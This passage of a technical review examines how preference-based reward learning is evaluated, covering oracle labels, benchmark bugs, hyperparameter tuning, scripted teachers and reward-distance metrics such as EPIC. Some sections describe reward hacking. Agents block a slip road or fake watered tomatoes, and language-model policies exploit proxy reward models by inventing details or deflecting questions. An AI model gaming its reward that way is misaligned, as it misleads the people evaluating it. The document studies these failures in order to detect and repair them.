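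Agents can outperform the recorded behaviour even with a wrong reward, so imitation isn't the whole explanation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used the true reward and three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On Hopper data from a partly trained policy, the recorded episodes lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. The algorithm ATAC kept the robot up for 808 steps with the true reward and for at least 997 with each of the wrong ones. The return in this dataset is almost proportional to episode length, although surviving longer doesn't always mean scoring higher.

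Li and colleagues attribute this to a survival instinct. Offline algorithms can't try out actions, so they treat whatever is missing from the data as dangerous. This pessimism makes the agent prefer behaviour that stays within the recorded situations for a long time. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so staying within the data means keeping the robot upright. The instinct helps little in HalfCheetah, where episodes always last 1,000 steps, and agents trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched imitation in most cases. It also helps less when the recordings come from many different policies, because an agent can then survive in ways that earn little reward.

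An algorithm with a strong survival instinct could therefore look good at learning from preferences while barely using them. Li and colleagues raise this possibility for offline benchmarks in general, but it is hard to confirm from their figures because they also removed the recorded falls from the data whenever they used a wrong reward. On Walker2d data from a partly trained policy, ATAC and CQL both survived for nearly 1,000 steps with the true reward. With a reward of zero, ATAC survived for 1,000 steps and CQL for 105. But CQL survived for only 130 steps with the true reward when the falls were removed, so the edit to the data accounts for most of its drop. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that CQL relied on the reward and ATAC didn't.

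The finding still suggests a second reading of Yuan and colleagues' locomotion results. With IQL, their policies scored almost the same with crowd labels as with oracle labels. The crowd's labels may have been as useful as the oracle's, or the data may have been so good that the labels hardly mattered. Adding a row for a constant reward would help distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues propose measuring how much a dataset helps by training an algorithm on all three wrong rewards and taking the worst result:

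$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^\star}{J^\star - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

$J^\star$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true-reward return among the agents trained on wrong rewards. If $J^\star$ is 100, the bias is 5 when $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 80 and 1 when $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 0.

Even if a constant reward works well on a dataset, a badly learned reward may not. On the Hopper data that mixes behaviour from many stages of training, Shin and colleagues found no loss from a constant reward. Yet Kim and colleagues' standard model scored 11.6 there with human labels, while the task reward gave 83.1. The two studies used different offline algorithms, so their results don't conflict, but the second is a reason not to dismiss every score from such a dataset. None of these experiments showed two preference-based methods changing rank when tested on data that needs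 a reward. More likely, methods of different quality get similar scores, and small differences then decide the ranking.

### When the benchmark changes

Meta-World, a common source of oracle labels, has had two sets of rewards. In the first version, the reward for picking up an object and placing it reached about 1,200 per step. Its developers later overwrote these rewards with a second version, in which rewards in every task range from 0 to 10 per step. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributed the gap between its baselines and the original ones to this update, which followed users' complaints about the old rewards. Other papers continued to compare results across the two versions.

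McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran three algorithms that learn ten tasks at once, called Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE. They differ in how the network shares what it learns between tasks. The scores are success rates in per cent, and the published ones all come from a single 2024 paper:

| Algorithm | Published | Rerun, first rewards | Rerun, second rewards |
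|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |

The published ranking puts Soft Modularization last, 17 points behind MOORE. Soft Modularization's published score matches its rerun on the first version of the rewards, while MOORE's came from the second. When both train on the second version, MOORE's lead disappears and Soft Modularization is ahead by 1.7 points. That difference is too small to call Soft Modularization better, and on a larger set of 50 tasks McLean and colleagues describe the two as level.

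Soft Modularization shows a larger reversal against PaCo, from nearly 14 points behind to 11 points ahead. The newer rewards explain only part of this change, since they would have brought Soft Modularization level with PaCo's published score. The rest comes from PaCo scoring 12 points lower in the rerun than its published score.

McLean and colleagues graded every agent by success rate, so the measure stayed the same while the training reward changed. Their agents learned from the task reward. In a preference experiment, rewriting that reward would change the oracle's labels as well as the reference policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant would leave every error-free label unchanged, but the developers had redesigned these rewards, so some labels would probably flip. McLean and colleagues didn't test this, but a preference-based paper that copies a baseline's score from an older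 paper may be comparing agents whose labels came from different versions of the reward.

AntMaze provides a cleaner reversal, because one group ran both halves of the comparison. An and colleagues found a bug in how the benchmark sets its goals. Its recorded data assume that the goal moves to a random location in each episode, but the test environment always uses the same one. They tested three methods before and after correcting the environment, all of them trained with the task reward:

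| Medium maze | Goal in the test | Imitating the best 10% of recordings | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play" data | Fixed (original) | 48.7 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| | Random (corrected) | 10.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| "Diverse" data | Fixed (original) | 35.5 | 24.4 | 66.2 |
| | Random (corrected) | 10.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

IQL goes from first to last on both. On the "diverse" data, its gap to CQL after the correction is within the noise, but its gap to imitation is larger than the noise. On two large mazes, IQL stays first, but its lead shrinks from more than 40 points to about 3.

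An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their main results for this reason. The Preference Transformer had its largest lead on this benchmark, where Kim and colleagues trained all their policies with IQL. Its 49.4 against 20.2 may well reflect a better learned reward, since both figures come from the same test. But that test measured reaching one fixed goal, using recordings made for many goals, and the result might not hold after the correction.

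### Return, success and what people prefer

Even when the labels and benchmark are fixed, the ranking of two policies can depend on whether researchers score them by return or by success rate. The two scores can rank policies in opposite orders when the reward function gives credit for intermediate progress. Suppose a Meta-World episode lasts 500 steps. One robot arm quickly brings an object close to its destination and holds it there, receiving a reward of 8 per step, but never finishes the task. Another makes little progress for 400 steps, receiving 2 per step, then finishes and receives 10 per step for the remaining 100. The first arm's return is 4,000 and the second's is 1,800, although only the second completed the task.

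The problem gets worse if the episode ends at success, because the agent then stops collecting reward. When Li and colleagues made Meta-World episodes end this way, they also shifted the true reward to range from −1 to 0, so that extra steps lower the return. They note that under the random and sign-reversed rewards, failed recordings generally have much higher returns than successful ones because they last longer. Success rate avoids this problem, but it scores a smooth movement and a clumsy one the same. None of these papers reports both return and success rate for the same preference-trained agents and finds that the ranking reverses.

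Return and human preference can rank two algorithms in opposite orders even if the reward omits only one quality that people care about. This table uses invented numbers for two algorithms that each produce a walking robot, with forward speed as the task reward.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (reward per step) | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Return over 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 4,400 |
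| Episodes in which the robot lurches | 80% | 10% |
| Wins in 100 comparisons by people | 28 | 72 |

Suppose people prefer a steady robot to one that lurches, and otherwise choose the faster one, which is always A's. B wins whenever A's robot lurches and B's doesn't, which happens in $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of random pairings. A is therefore better by return and B by human preference, and more runs would only make both results more certain.

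The omission doesn't always change the winner. If A's robot lurched in half its episodes, B would win $0.5 \times 0.9 = 45\%$ of the comparisons, and A would lead on both scores. How often the two scores produce different winners among real algorithms is an open question. In Kim and colleagues' small evaluation on AntMaze, the same method was best on both.

### Tuning on the task reward

Every learning algorithm has settings that somebody must choose, such as the learning rate or the degree of pessimism. The usual way is to try several and keep the one with the highest score. If the score is the task return, the researcher is using information that a person with only preferences to offer wouldn't have. This can change the ranking if some algorithms depend on their settings more than others. Again with invented scores:

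| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Algorithm B | 71 | 72 | 72 | 73 | 73 | 72 |

With settings tuned on the task return, A beats B 80 to 73. A user who has to pick a setting blindly can expect 65 from A and 72 from B, so B is the better choice.

Li and colleagues' experiment shows how easily the task reward can still affect the results. They wanted to know what agents learn without the right reward, but for four of their five algorithms they used the true score to choose the settings, separately for each dataset and each wrong reward. Choosing among at most four combinations of settings can't have taught a robot to hop, but it gave the wrong-reward agents some help from the true reward.

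Li and colleagues guarded against a related error by reporting results from ten new runs instead of the ones used for tuning. In one case on Hopper, an algorithm called PSPI, trained on random rewards, averaged a score of 101.1 over the two tuning runs and 58.8 over the new ones. If they had reported the tuning runs, they would have presented a mediocre result as expert performance. New runs remove this kind of luck, but algorithm A would keep its advantage in the table above because its fourth setting really is better, even though the user has no way to find it.

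Even the number of labels can be a tuned setting. On the Walker2d data with mixed behaviour, Kim and colleagues used 500 human labels. An and colleagues reduced this to 100 because they found a smaller set was enough for "reasonable performance", presumably judged by the task scores. With 100 labels, the Preference Transformer with IQL averaged 43.3, with a standard deviation of 39.8, and An and colleagues' own method averaged 50.9. With 500 labels, Kim and colleagues reported 71.3 for the Preference Transformer. The order of the two methods on this dataset could therefore depend on the number of labels. However, An and colleagues' method might also have improved with 500 labels, so these results don't show that they picked a number that favoured it.

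Using a published algorithm's default settings, as Kim and colleagues did with IQL, avoids new tuning. But the defaults still depend partly on the task reward, because IQL's developers chose them for agents trained on it. A stricter experiment would choose the settings on other tasks, or by how well the learned reward predicts held-out human labels. It could also let a person choose among the finished policies, as the drone's annotator did, provided the time spent watching them counts as human feedback.

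## When is a known reward a fair test?

A known reward with oracle labels is a fair test of whether an algorithm can recover an objective, and it makes sense to run this test early. Suppose a method gets thousands of error-free answers about a simple goal, such as walking forward fast, and still trains a robot that falls over. It would be rash to trust it with a goal that exists only in someone's head, when answers about that goal are fewer and less consistent.

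(There is an exception. A method that assumes people judge by regret may do badly with an oracle that judges by summed reward, yet work well with people. But researchers can compute regret-based labels from a known reward too, so they can fix this by changing the teacher's judging rule.)

A known reward also helps researchers locate a fault. If an agent trained on human preferences does badly, they can replace the human labels with error-free ones generated from the known reward to check whether labeling errors are the cause. They can then train an agent directly on the task reward to check whether the problem lies in reward learning.

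Scripted labels also make large comparisons practical. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which pairs to label. With ten runs per method and 2,000 labels per run, that takes 120,000 labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses every pair from up to 324 recorded trajectories, or up to 52,326 pairs. A program can label them all in moments, and another laboratory that runs it on the same trajectories will get the same labels.

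In Metcalf and colleagues' experiments, walkers trained on crowd workers' labels ended up performing worse than those trained on an oracle's labels. They still conclude that synthetic labels are justified for developing methods and for ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

### Teachers with deliberate flaws

An obvious objection to the oracle is that people make mistakes and it doesn't. Lee and colleagues responded with a family of imperfect scripted teachers, all based on the Bradley–Terry formula with two added settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

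$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^j_t, a^j_t)\big)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a segment and $r$ is the task reward. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistently the teacher picks the better segment, from a coin toss at 0 to no errors as it approaches infinity. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives the early steps less weight, to imitate a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. Each teacher has only one flaw, so that researchers can see its effect separately:

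| Teacher | How it differs from the oracle | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Often picks the worse segment when the two are close | $\beta = 1$ |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to later steps | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistaken | Reverses its answer at random | One answer in ten |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two poor segments | Both returns below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the segments are close | Returns differ by less than a threshold |

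The equal teacher calls a tie when the returns of two segments differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, in a segment of the same length. If the policy earns 500 in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 in a 50-step segment, so the threshold is 2.5.

Lee and colleagues measure robustness by training an algorithm with the oracle and with each flawed teacher, then comparing the normalised returns (or success rates, for robot arms). They summarise ten runs by averaging the middle half of the results. A robust algorithm loses little when a flawed teacher replaces the oracle. Neither of the two algorithms they tested was robust, because both often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. But on a four-legged walking task, the equal and skipping teachers produced better policies than the oracle did. This fits Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that ties helped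 their crowd-trained policies in the first round.

The results for the stochastic teacher are hard to compare between tasks because its error rate depends on the scale of the reward. If one segment's return is 1 higher than another's, the teacher picks it 73% of the time. If the reward is multiplied by ten, which doesn't change the goal, the teacher picks that segment more than 99.99% of the time. Lee and colleagues adjusted the skipping and equal teachers for differences in scale between tasks, but used $\beta = 1$ for the stochastic teacher on every task.

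Even with these flaws, every teacher's answers depend only on the rewards that $r$ assigns to the steps of the two segments, plus chance, so none of the flaws gives a teacher a different goal. If two segments earn the same reward at every step but the robot lurches in one of them, no teacher will systematically favour the steadier robot. The stochastic and mistaken teachers still pick the segment with the higher return more often than not. The skipping and equal teachers sometimes decline to pick a winner, but they never pick the wrong one. The myopic teacher can consistently prefer a segment with a lower return, but only because it gives later rewards more weight. The last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the total weight.

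Lee and colleagues then score every policy by the same $r$. Their robustness measure therefore shows how well an algorithm learns the right goal from poor labels. An algorithm could score perfectly on this measure without producing a steady walk, even if that is what users want.

Even conclusions about how to collect labels may not carry over from scripted teachers to people. With scripted teachers on the four-legged task, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs about which the learned reward was uncertain worked better than choosing pairs at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar comparison using crowd labels collected by Yuan and colleagues, and none of its methods did better with actively chosen pairs than with random ones. None of the methods predicted the crowd's choices well either, possibly because people in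 the crowd had conflicting preferences, which a scripted teacher with one reward can't reproduce.

### Telling people the objective

Researchers can also explain a known reward to people and ask them to judge clips by it, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery game. The labels then reflect how people actually compare clips, and the researchers can still check them against the reward.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this design to compare two labelling interfaces. Their new interface had done better in simulation, but the simulated user chose what to compare by looking up the true returns, which no real user can do. So they recruited ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, who trained the one-legged Hopper for 21 minutes with each interface.

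One interface showed two clips at a time. The other showed all the recorded clips, sorted by similarity, and let participants mark one group of clips as better than another. The system turned each group comparison into several labels by pairing clips from the two groups, so comparing a group of five with a group of eight gave eight labels. The instructions, which matched those for Metcalf and colleagues' walking task, told participants to judge clips first by distance to the right and to use height to break ties.

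| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that disagreed with the task reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained policies | 648 | 1,043 |

Participants also produced 86.7% more labels with groups in the same time. Because the study had only ten participants, Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in return is statistically significant.

Counting every disagreement with the task reward as a mistake is more reasonable in this study than in the backflip or drone experiments, where about 40% of human labels disagreed with the reward, because these participants had agreed to judge by a stated goal. The much lower disagreement rate suggests that people can label fairly accurately when they know what to look for, although clips of a beginner Hopper may be easier to tell apart than clips of powerloops. Similarly, the groupwise interface may have had fewer mistakes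 because its users picked groups that were obviously different.

But the instructions differed from the reward. Hopper's standard reward increases with forward speed, includes a bonus for staying up and a small penalty for effort, and adds nothing for extra height. If the study used that reward, a participant who broke a tie by height could have followed the instructions exactly and still made a "mistake".

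*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tests a way of choosing informative questions, shows the same problem more clearly, in numbers. It told 25 participants that a delivery robot should avoid crossing asphalt, and that grass might use more energy. It then used a reward written to match these instructions. For each unit of distance, the reward subtracts 1, plus a further 5 on asphalt, 2 on grass and 0.1 on paved ground or concrete.

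If all these distances use the same unit, the penalty is 6 per unit of asphalt and 1.1 per unit of paved ground, so a paved detour is worthwhile if it is up to about 5.5 times as long as the asphalt it avoids. The instructions described in the paper don't mention this limit. A participant who would accept a detour ten times as long is following them, but the researchers would count the reward learned from that participant as less accurate. With their method, the median correlation between the learned reward and their formula was 0.78 for delivery and 0.97 for a second task, carrying coffee across a table without passing over electronics. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers on the table task came from participants who didn't follow the instructions, but participants may also have weighed electronics against distance differently from the formula.

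High scores for policies or learned rewards in such a study show that real people can communicate a stated goal through the interface. The participants had to notice differences, stay attentive and judge clips in their own way, so the study shows more than a test with a scripted teacher could. The scores don't show that the method can discover a goal that people bring with them. A participant who finds the winning hop ugly is supposed to ignore that, and researchers count it as an error if the dislike affects their choice.

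Researchers can make the error rate more meaningful by telling participants the exact value of everything the reward counts and checking that they understand it, as Knox and colleagues did. Kompatscher and colleagues taught Hopper to do a double backflip with 1,032 labels in 34 minutes, but they had no known reward to score it against, so they could only show the result.

### Repairing a flawed reward with a hidden one

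A designer often has a reward that captures part of the goal but also encourages unwanted behavior. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, test whether preferences can repair such a reward. They specify two rewards for each task. The algorithm receives the flawed one, often called a proxy. The researchers use the other, which is hidden from the algorithm, to generate the preference labels and score the policies.

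| Task | Flawed reward | Hidden reward | What an agent learns from the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules | Health and economic outcomes | Also includes the political cost of lockdowns | To keep strict rules when infections are low |
| Dosing insulin | Mainly the cost of treatment | The patient's health risk | To save money at the patient's expense |
| Merging traffic | Average speed of vehicles | Average commute time | To block the slip road so that motorway traffic keeps moving |
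| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that the agent has watered | To visit a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ to the flawed reward. It trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects preferences between that policy's episodes and those of a reference policy, for example one that imitates a few demonstrations. It then refits $g$ and repeats the process. The fitting procedure discourages changes to the rewards of episodes that the flawed reward already ranked correctly. When the flawed reward ranked a pair wrongly, the procedure tends to lower the worse episode's reward instead of raising the better one's, since most known cases of reward hacking involve bad behaviour that receives too much reward.

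Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score a policy $\pi$ by

$$\text{score} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $J$ is the average return under the hidden reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is a policy trained directly on the hidden reward. This fixes one fault of B-Pref's normalised return. If the three policies collect 800, 500 and 1,000, the score is 0.6. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode raises all three returns by 1,000 and leaves the score at 0.6.

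Over three runs per task, the repair method matched or beat every alternative within the label limit. Cao and colleagues' method, which also learns a correction, had helped on robot arms but struggled with these more misleading rewards even after collecting many labels. Several alternatives improved and then got worse with more labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that these alternatives are impractical without a true reward to check against, because a user wouldn't know when to stop collecting labels.

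This is a harder and more realistic test than recovering the benchmark's only reward, since an agent can't pass it by optimising the reward the designers wrote down. A good score shows that preferences supplied something the available reward lacked.

However, the hidden reward is still a formula that researchers chose, and a program uses it to label every pair, with some random noise. The program has access to everything the formula counts, but a health official comparing two simulated epidemics might not notice the political cost, or might weigh it differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have the program compare whole episodes, to avoid the unrealistic assumption that people judge short segments by summed reward. But an insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, so real judges would need a summary, and their answers would depend on what it included.

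### "Gold" reward models for language

Researchers who train language models use much the same design. Their learned reward comes from a reward model, a network that scores written answers. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model too aggressively. To avoid the expense of human feedback, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a smaller proxy to imitate it, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They found that training the policy on the proxy can eventually reduce the gold score, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

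*AlpacaFarm* (2023) later tested how realistic simulated labels have to be, and reports that random noise in the labels was the most important factor in reproducing this decline. This is a good argument for B-Pref's flawed teachers, because researchers who use only error-free labels may miss a failure that would occur with human labels.

Unlike the hidden insulin reward, a gold model can be trained on human choices, so it may include preferences that nobody has written down. It also has errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a gold model that agreed with 75.2% of human choices in its validation data, which may be close to the best possible, since people also disagree with each other. The same model then served as both labeller and judge, so a policy that exploited its errors would receive a high score.

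*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used two gold models, which makes its conclusions less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The researchers also tested the policies' behaviour directly, which shows what went wrong in a way that a difference between two scores can't. In 97% to 100% of tests, policies trained on one proxy invented details about things that don't exist. Policies trained on the other deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

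Gold-model experiments give good evidence about how a policy can score well on a proxy reward but poorly on the gold model. They can't measure how far the gold model is from what people want, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommends judging the final system by new human comparisons.

### Writing preferences as checks

Researchers can also keep the task's goal and add explicit preferences about how the agent should achieve it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm that handles household objects. Its 37 preferences include keeping away from a particular object, picking up a mug by its handle, and protecting the table by putting the mug on a coaster. The benchmark checks each preference automatically, for example by measuring the distance between the arm and the object to avoid.

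Li and colleagues report the success rate alongside a satisfaction score:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{episode } n \text{ completes the task}] \; d_n, \qquad d_n \in \{0, \tfrac14, \tfrac34, 1\}$$

The mark $d_n$ measures how well episode $n$ met the preference, and it is zero if the episode fails the task. If a robot completes 9 of 10 tasks but meets the preference fully in 3 of those and not at all in the other 6, its success rate is 90% and its satisfaction score is 30%.

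They tested six existing models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The strongest, called $\pi_{0.5}$, had these results when the instruction included a preference that it hadn't been trained to follow:

| Kind of preference | Success rate | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| How the arm moves | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| How it carries out a skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| Which object or place to choose | 19.1% | 19.1% |

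The model looks almost perfect on the first two rows if judged only by success rate, but the satisfaction scores show that it mostly ignored the preferences. Even 25% may overstate how well it followed them, because both scores are exactly a quarter of the success rate. That would happen if every successful episode got the lowest mark above zero, or if a quarter of them got full marks and the rest got zero. Reporting how many episodes received each mark would show which happened.

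After training on demonstrations of the preferences, the model's overall satisfaction score rose to 82.5%, but it was only 28.4% when the objects were in an unfamiliar arrangement. These models received each preference as a sentence and learned from demonstrations, so the results are only weak evidence about learning from comparisons. But researchers could use the same checks to test whether an agent trained on comparisons had learned the preference or only the task.

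Li and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how plausible the preferences were, and the average was 8.35 out of 10. This supports the choice of preferences, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the marks for individual episodes. The benchmark also leaves out preferences that are implicit, open-ended or likely to change, because it has no automatic way to check them.

A high satisfaction score shows that an agent can respect a stated preference and still finish the job. It does not test preferences that people can recognise but not describe, which are the main reason for asking them to compare clips. For example, Cao and colleagues' volunteers may have disliked how clumsily an arm opened a window. A benchmark could include a limit on jerky movement, but someone would first have to work out that the volunteers disliked the jerkiness.

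## Can a learned reward be checked without training a policy on it?

Task return measures a policy, and it measures the learned reward only indirectly, because a reinforcement learning algorithm first has to turn that reward into behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this check can mislead. The algorithm may fail to optimise a good reward, which makes the reward look bad, or a bad reward may look good because its errors concern things the trained policy never does. As an example of the second problem, suppose a user likes place A best, then B, then C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if something later blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

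The check also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate reward needs its own training runs, and the result depends on the algorithm used to train the policy. In Yuan and colleagues' locomotion experiments, with the same kind of reward network, crowd labels looked as good as oracle labels under one algorithm and far worse under another. A researcher who saw only the second result might have concluded that the crowd labels were poor.

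### Rewards that fail with a new policy

Researchers usually train the policy and the learned reward together and evaluate that policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a new policy is trained on the finished reward. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each setting, they learned ten rewards from the labels of a scripted teacher that followed the Bradley–Terry model, froze them, and trained five new policies from scratch on each.

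They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the original policies collected more task reward, but new policies trained on the learned rewards collected less. Choosing a setting by the original policies' scores alone would have selected the one whose learned rewards were worst for training new policies.

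McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy that trains for longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of the labelled clips show good running. The learned reward is then trained on few examples of the stages between flailing and running, which a new policy has to pass through. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they didn't see the same effect of longer training in a small grid environment.

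The grid did show another cause of failure. It had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the task reward was for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the labels contained little information about the outside room, where a neural network can assign almost any value. Some networks gave squares in the outside room a higher reward than any inside, and new policies went there. Averaging five networks solved the problem, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original one. For example, if one network gives an outside square a false reward of 10, the other four give it 0, and all five give the inside squares 3, the average for the outside square is 2 and the agent stays inside. When a single network was used, almost as many new policies did much worse than the original as did much better. The original policies had performed about equally well in both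 cases, so their performance could not be used to predict which new policies would do worse.

Ibarz and colleagues had found similar failures on Atari games in 2018. These failures don't matter to someone who only wants the policy, because they can discard the reward. But someone who wants to train a different robot or use a better algorithm needs the reward to be right. McKinney and colleagues recommend retraining as a routine test, which is stricter than grading the original policy but takes more compute.

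### How far apart are two rewards?

Comparing the learned reward directly with the task reward takes less computation than training a policy. Subtracting one from the other won't work, because rewards with very different values can rank all policies the same way. For example, multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values but not how it ranks policies. Potential-based shaping also changes the values without changing which policies are optimal. Conversely, a reward with tiny values is numerically close to the same reward with its sign reversed, but the two rank policies in opposite order.

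Gleave and colleagues' distance, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), deals with this in two steps. The first removes any shaping. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it replaces the reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and adds the discounted average for leaving $s'$. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so it lowers the average by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. The discounted average for leaving $s'$ cancels the other shaping term in the same way. The last term removes any constant.

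Take an environment with two states, X and Y, that pays 1 for every move that ends in Y. Let $\gamma$ be 0.5, and shape the reward with a potential of 4 at Y and 0 at X:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For the shaped reward, moves from Y average −2.5 and all four moves average −0.5, so the value for staying at Y is $-1 + 0.5(-2.5) + 2.5 - 0.5(-0.5) = 0.5$, the same as for the original reward.

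The second step correlates the two transformed rewards over a sample of moves and converts the correlation $\rho$ into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by 1,000 doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the example, the original and shaped columns have a correlation of 0.6, which would give a distance of 0.45. After the first step, the columns are identical and the distance is 0.

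Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage from training on the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. The return under $R_A$ that the agent loses by following $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward. The constant $K$ is at least 1, and it grows if the sample contains few of the moves that the two policies make. This bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that earns a reward of typical size at every step has a discounted return of 100 times that size. The bound falls below this amount only when the distance is under about 0.06, even with the best possible $K$.

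In practice the distance predicted more than the bound promises. Gleave and colleagues tested it on PointMaze, in which a ball has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward from preferences and two from demonstrations, all generated by programs that used the task reward. They also wrote a trap reward, Mirage, which is identical to the task reward except that it pays more near a false goal on the far side of the wall. The returns below average nine runs:

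| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Task return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance goes with a good policy. The pattern also held in a maze that none of the rewards had been trained on, with the wall in a different place. The policies trained alongside the demonstration-based rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so both rewards would have passed the usual check. As in McKinney and colleagues' experiments, the fault appeared only when new policies were trained on the rewards.

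The main weakness, as Mirage shows, is that whoever picks the sample has to guess where the reward might be wrong. A ball that moves at random seldom reaches the false goal, and an expert's ball reaches it even less often, so the distance between Mirage and the task reward is very small on both samples. It rises to 0.40 only when the sample mixes random and expert moves, because the expert gets the ball round the wall and the random moves then carry it off course. Gleave and colleagues point out that training a policy has the same limitation, since it tests a reward only on the moves that occur during the test.

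### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC draws $s$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates rewards on moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. The independent sampling is deliberate, so that the comparison still holds in a different environment. It does no harm when the reward is a hand-written formula. But a learned reward has not been trained on anything like a teleporting robot, so its value there is close to arbitrary, and these values enter every average in EPIC's formula.

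Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw moves that are possible, or nearly so:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

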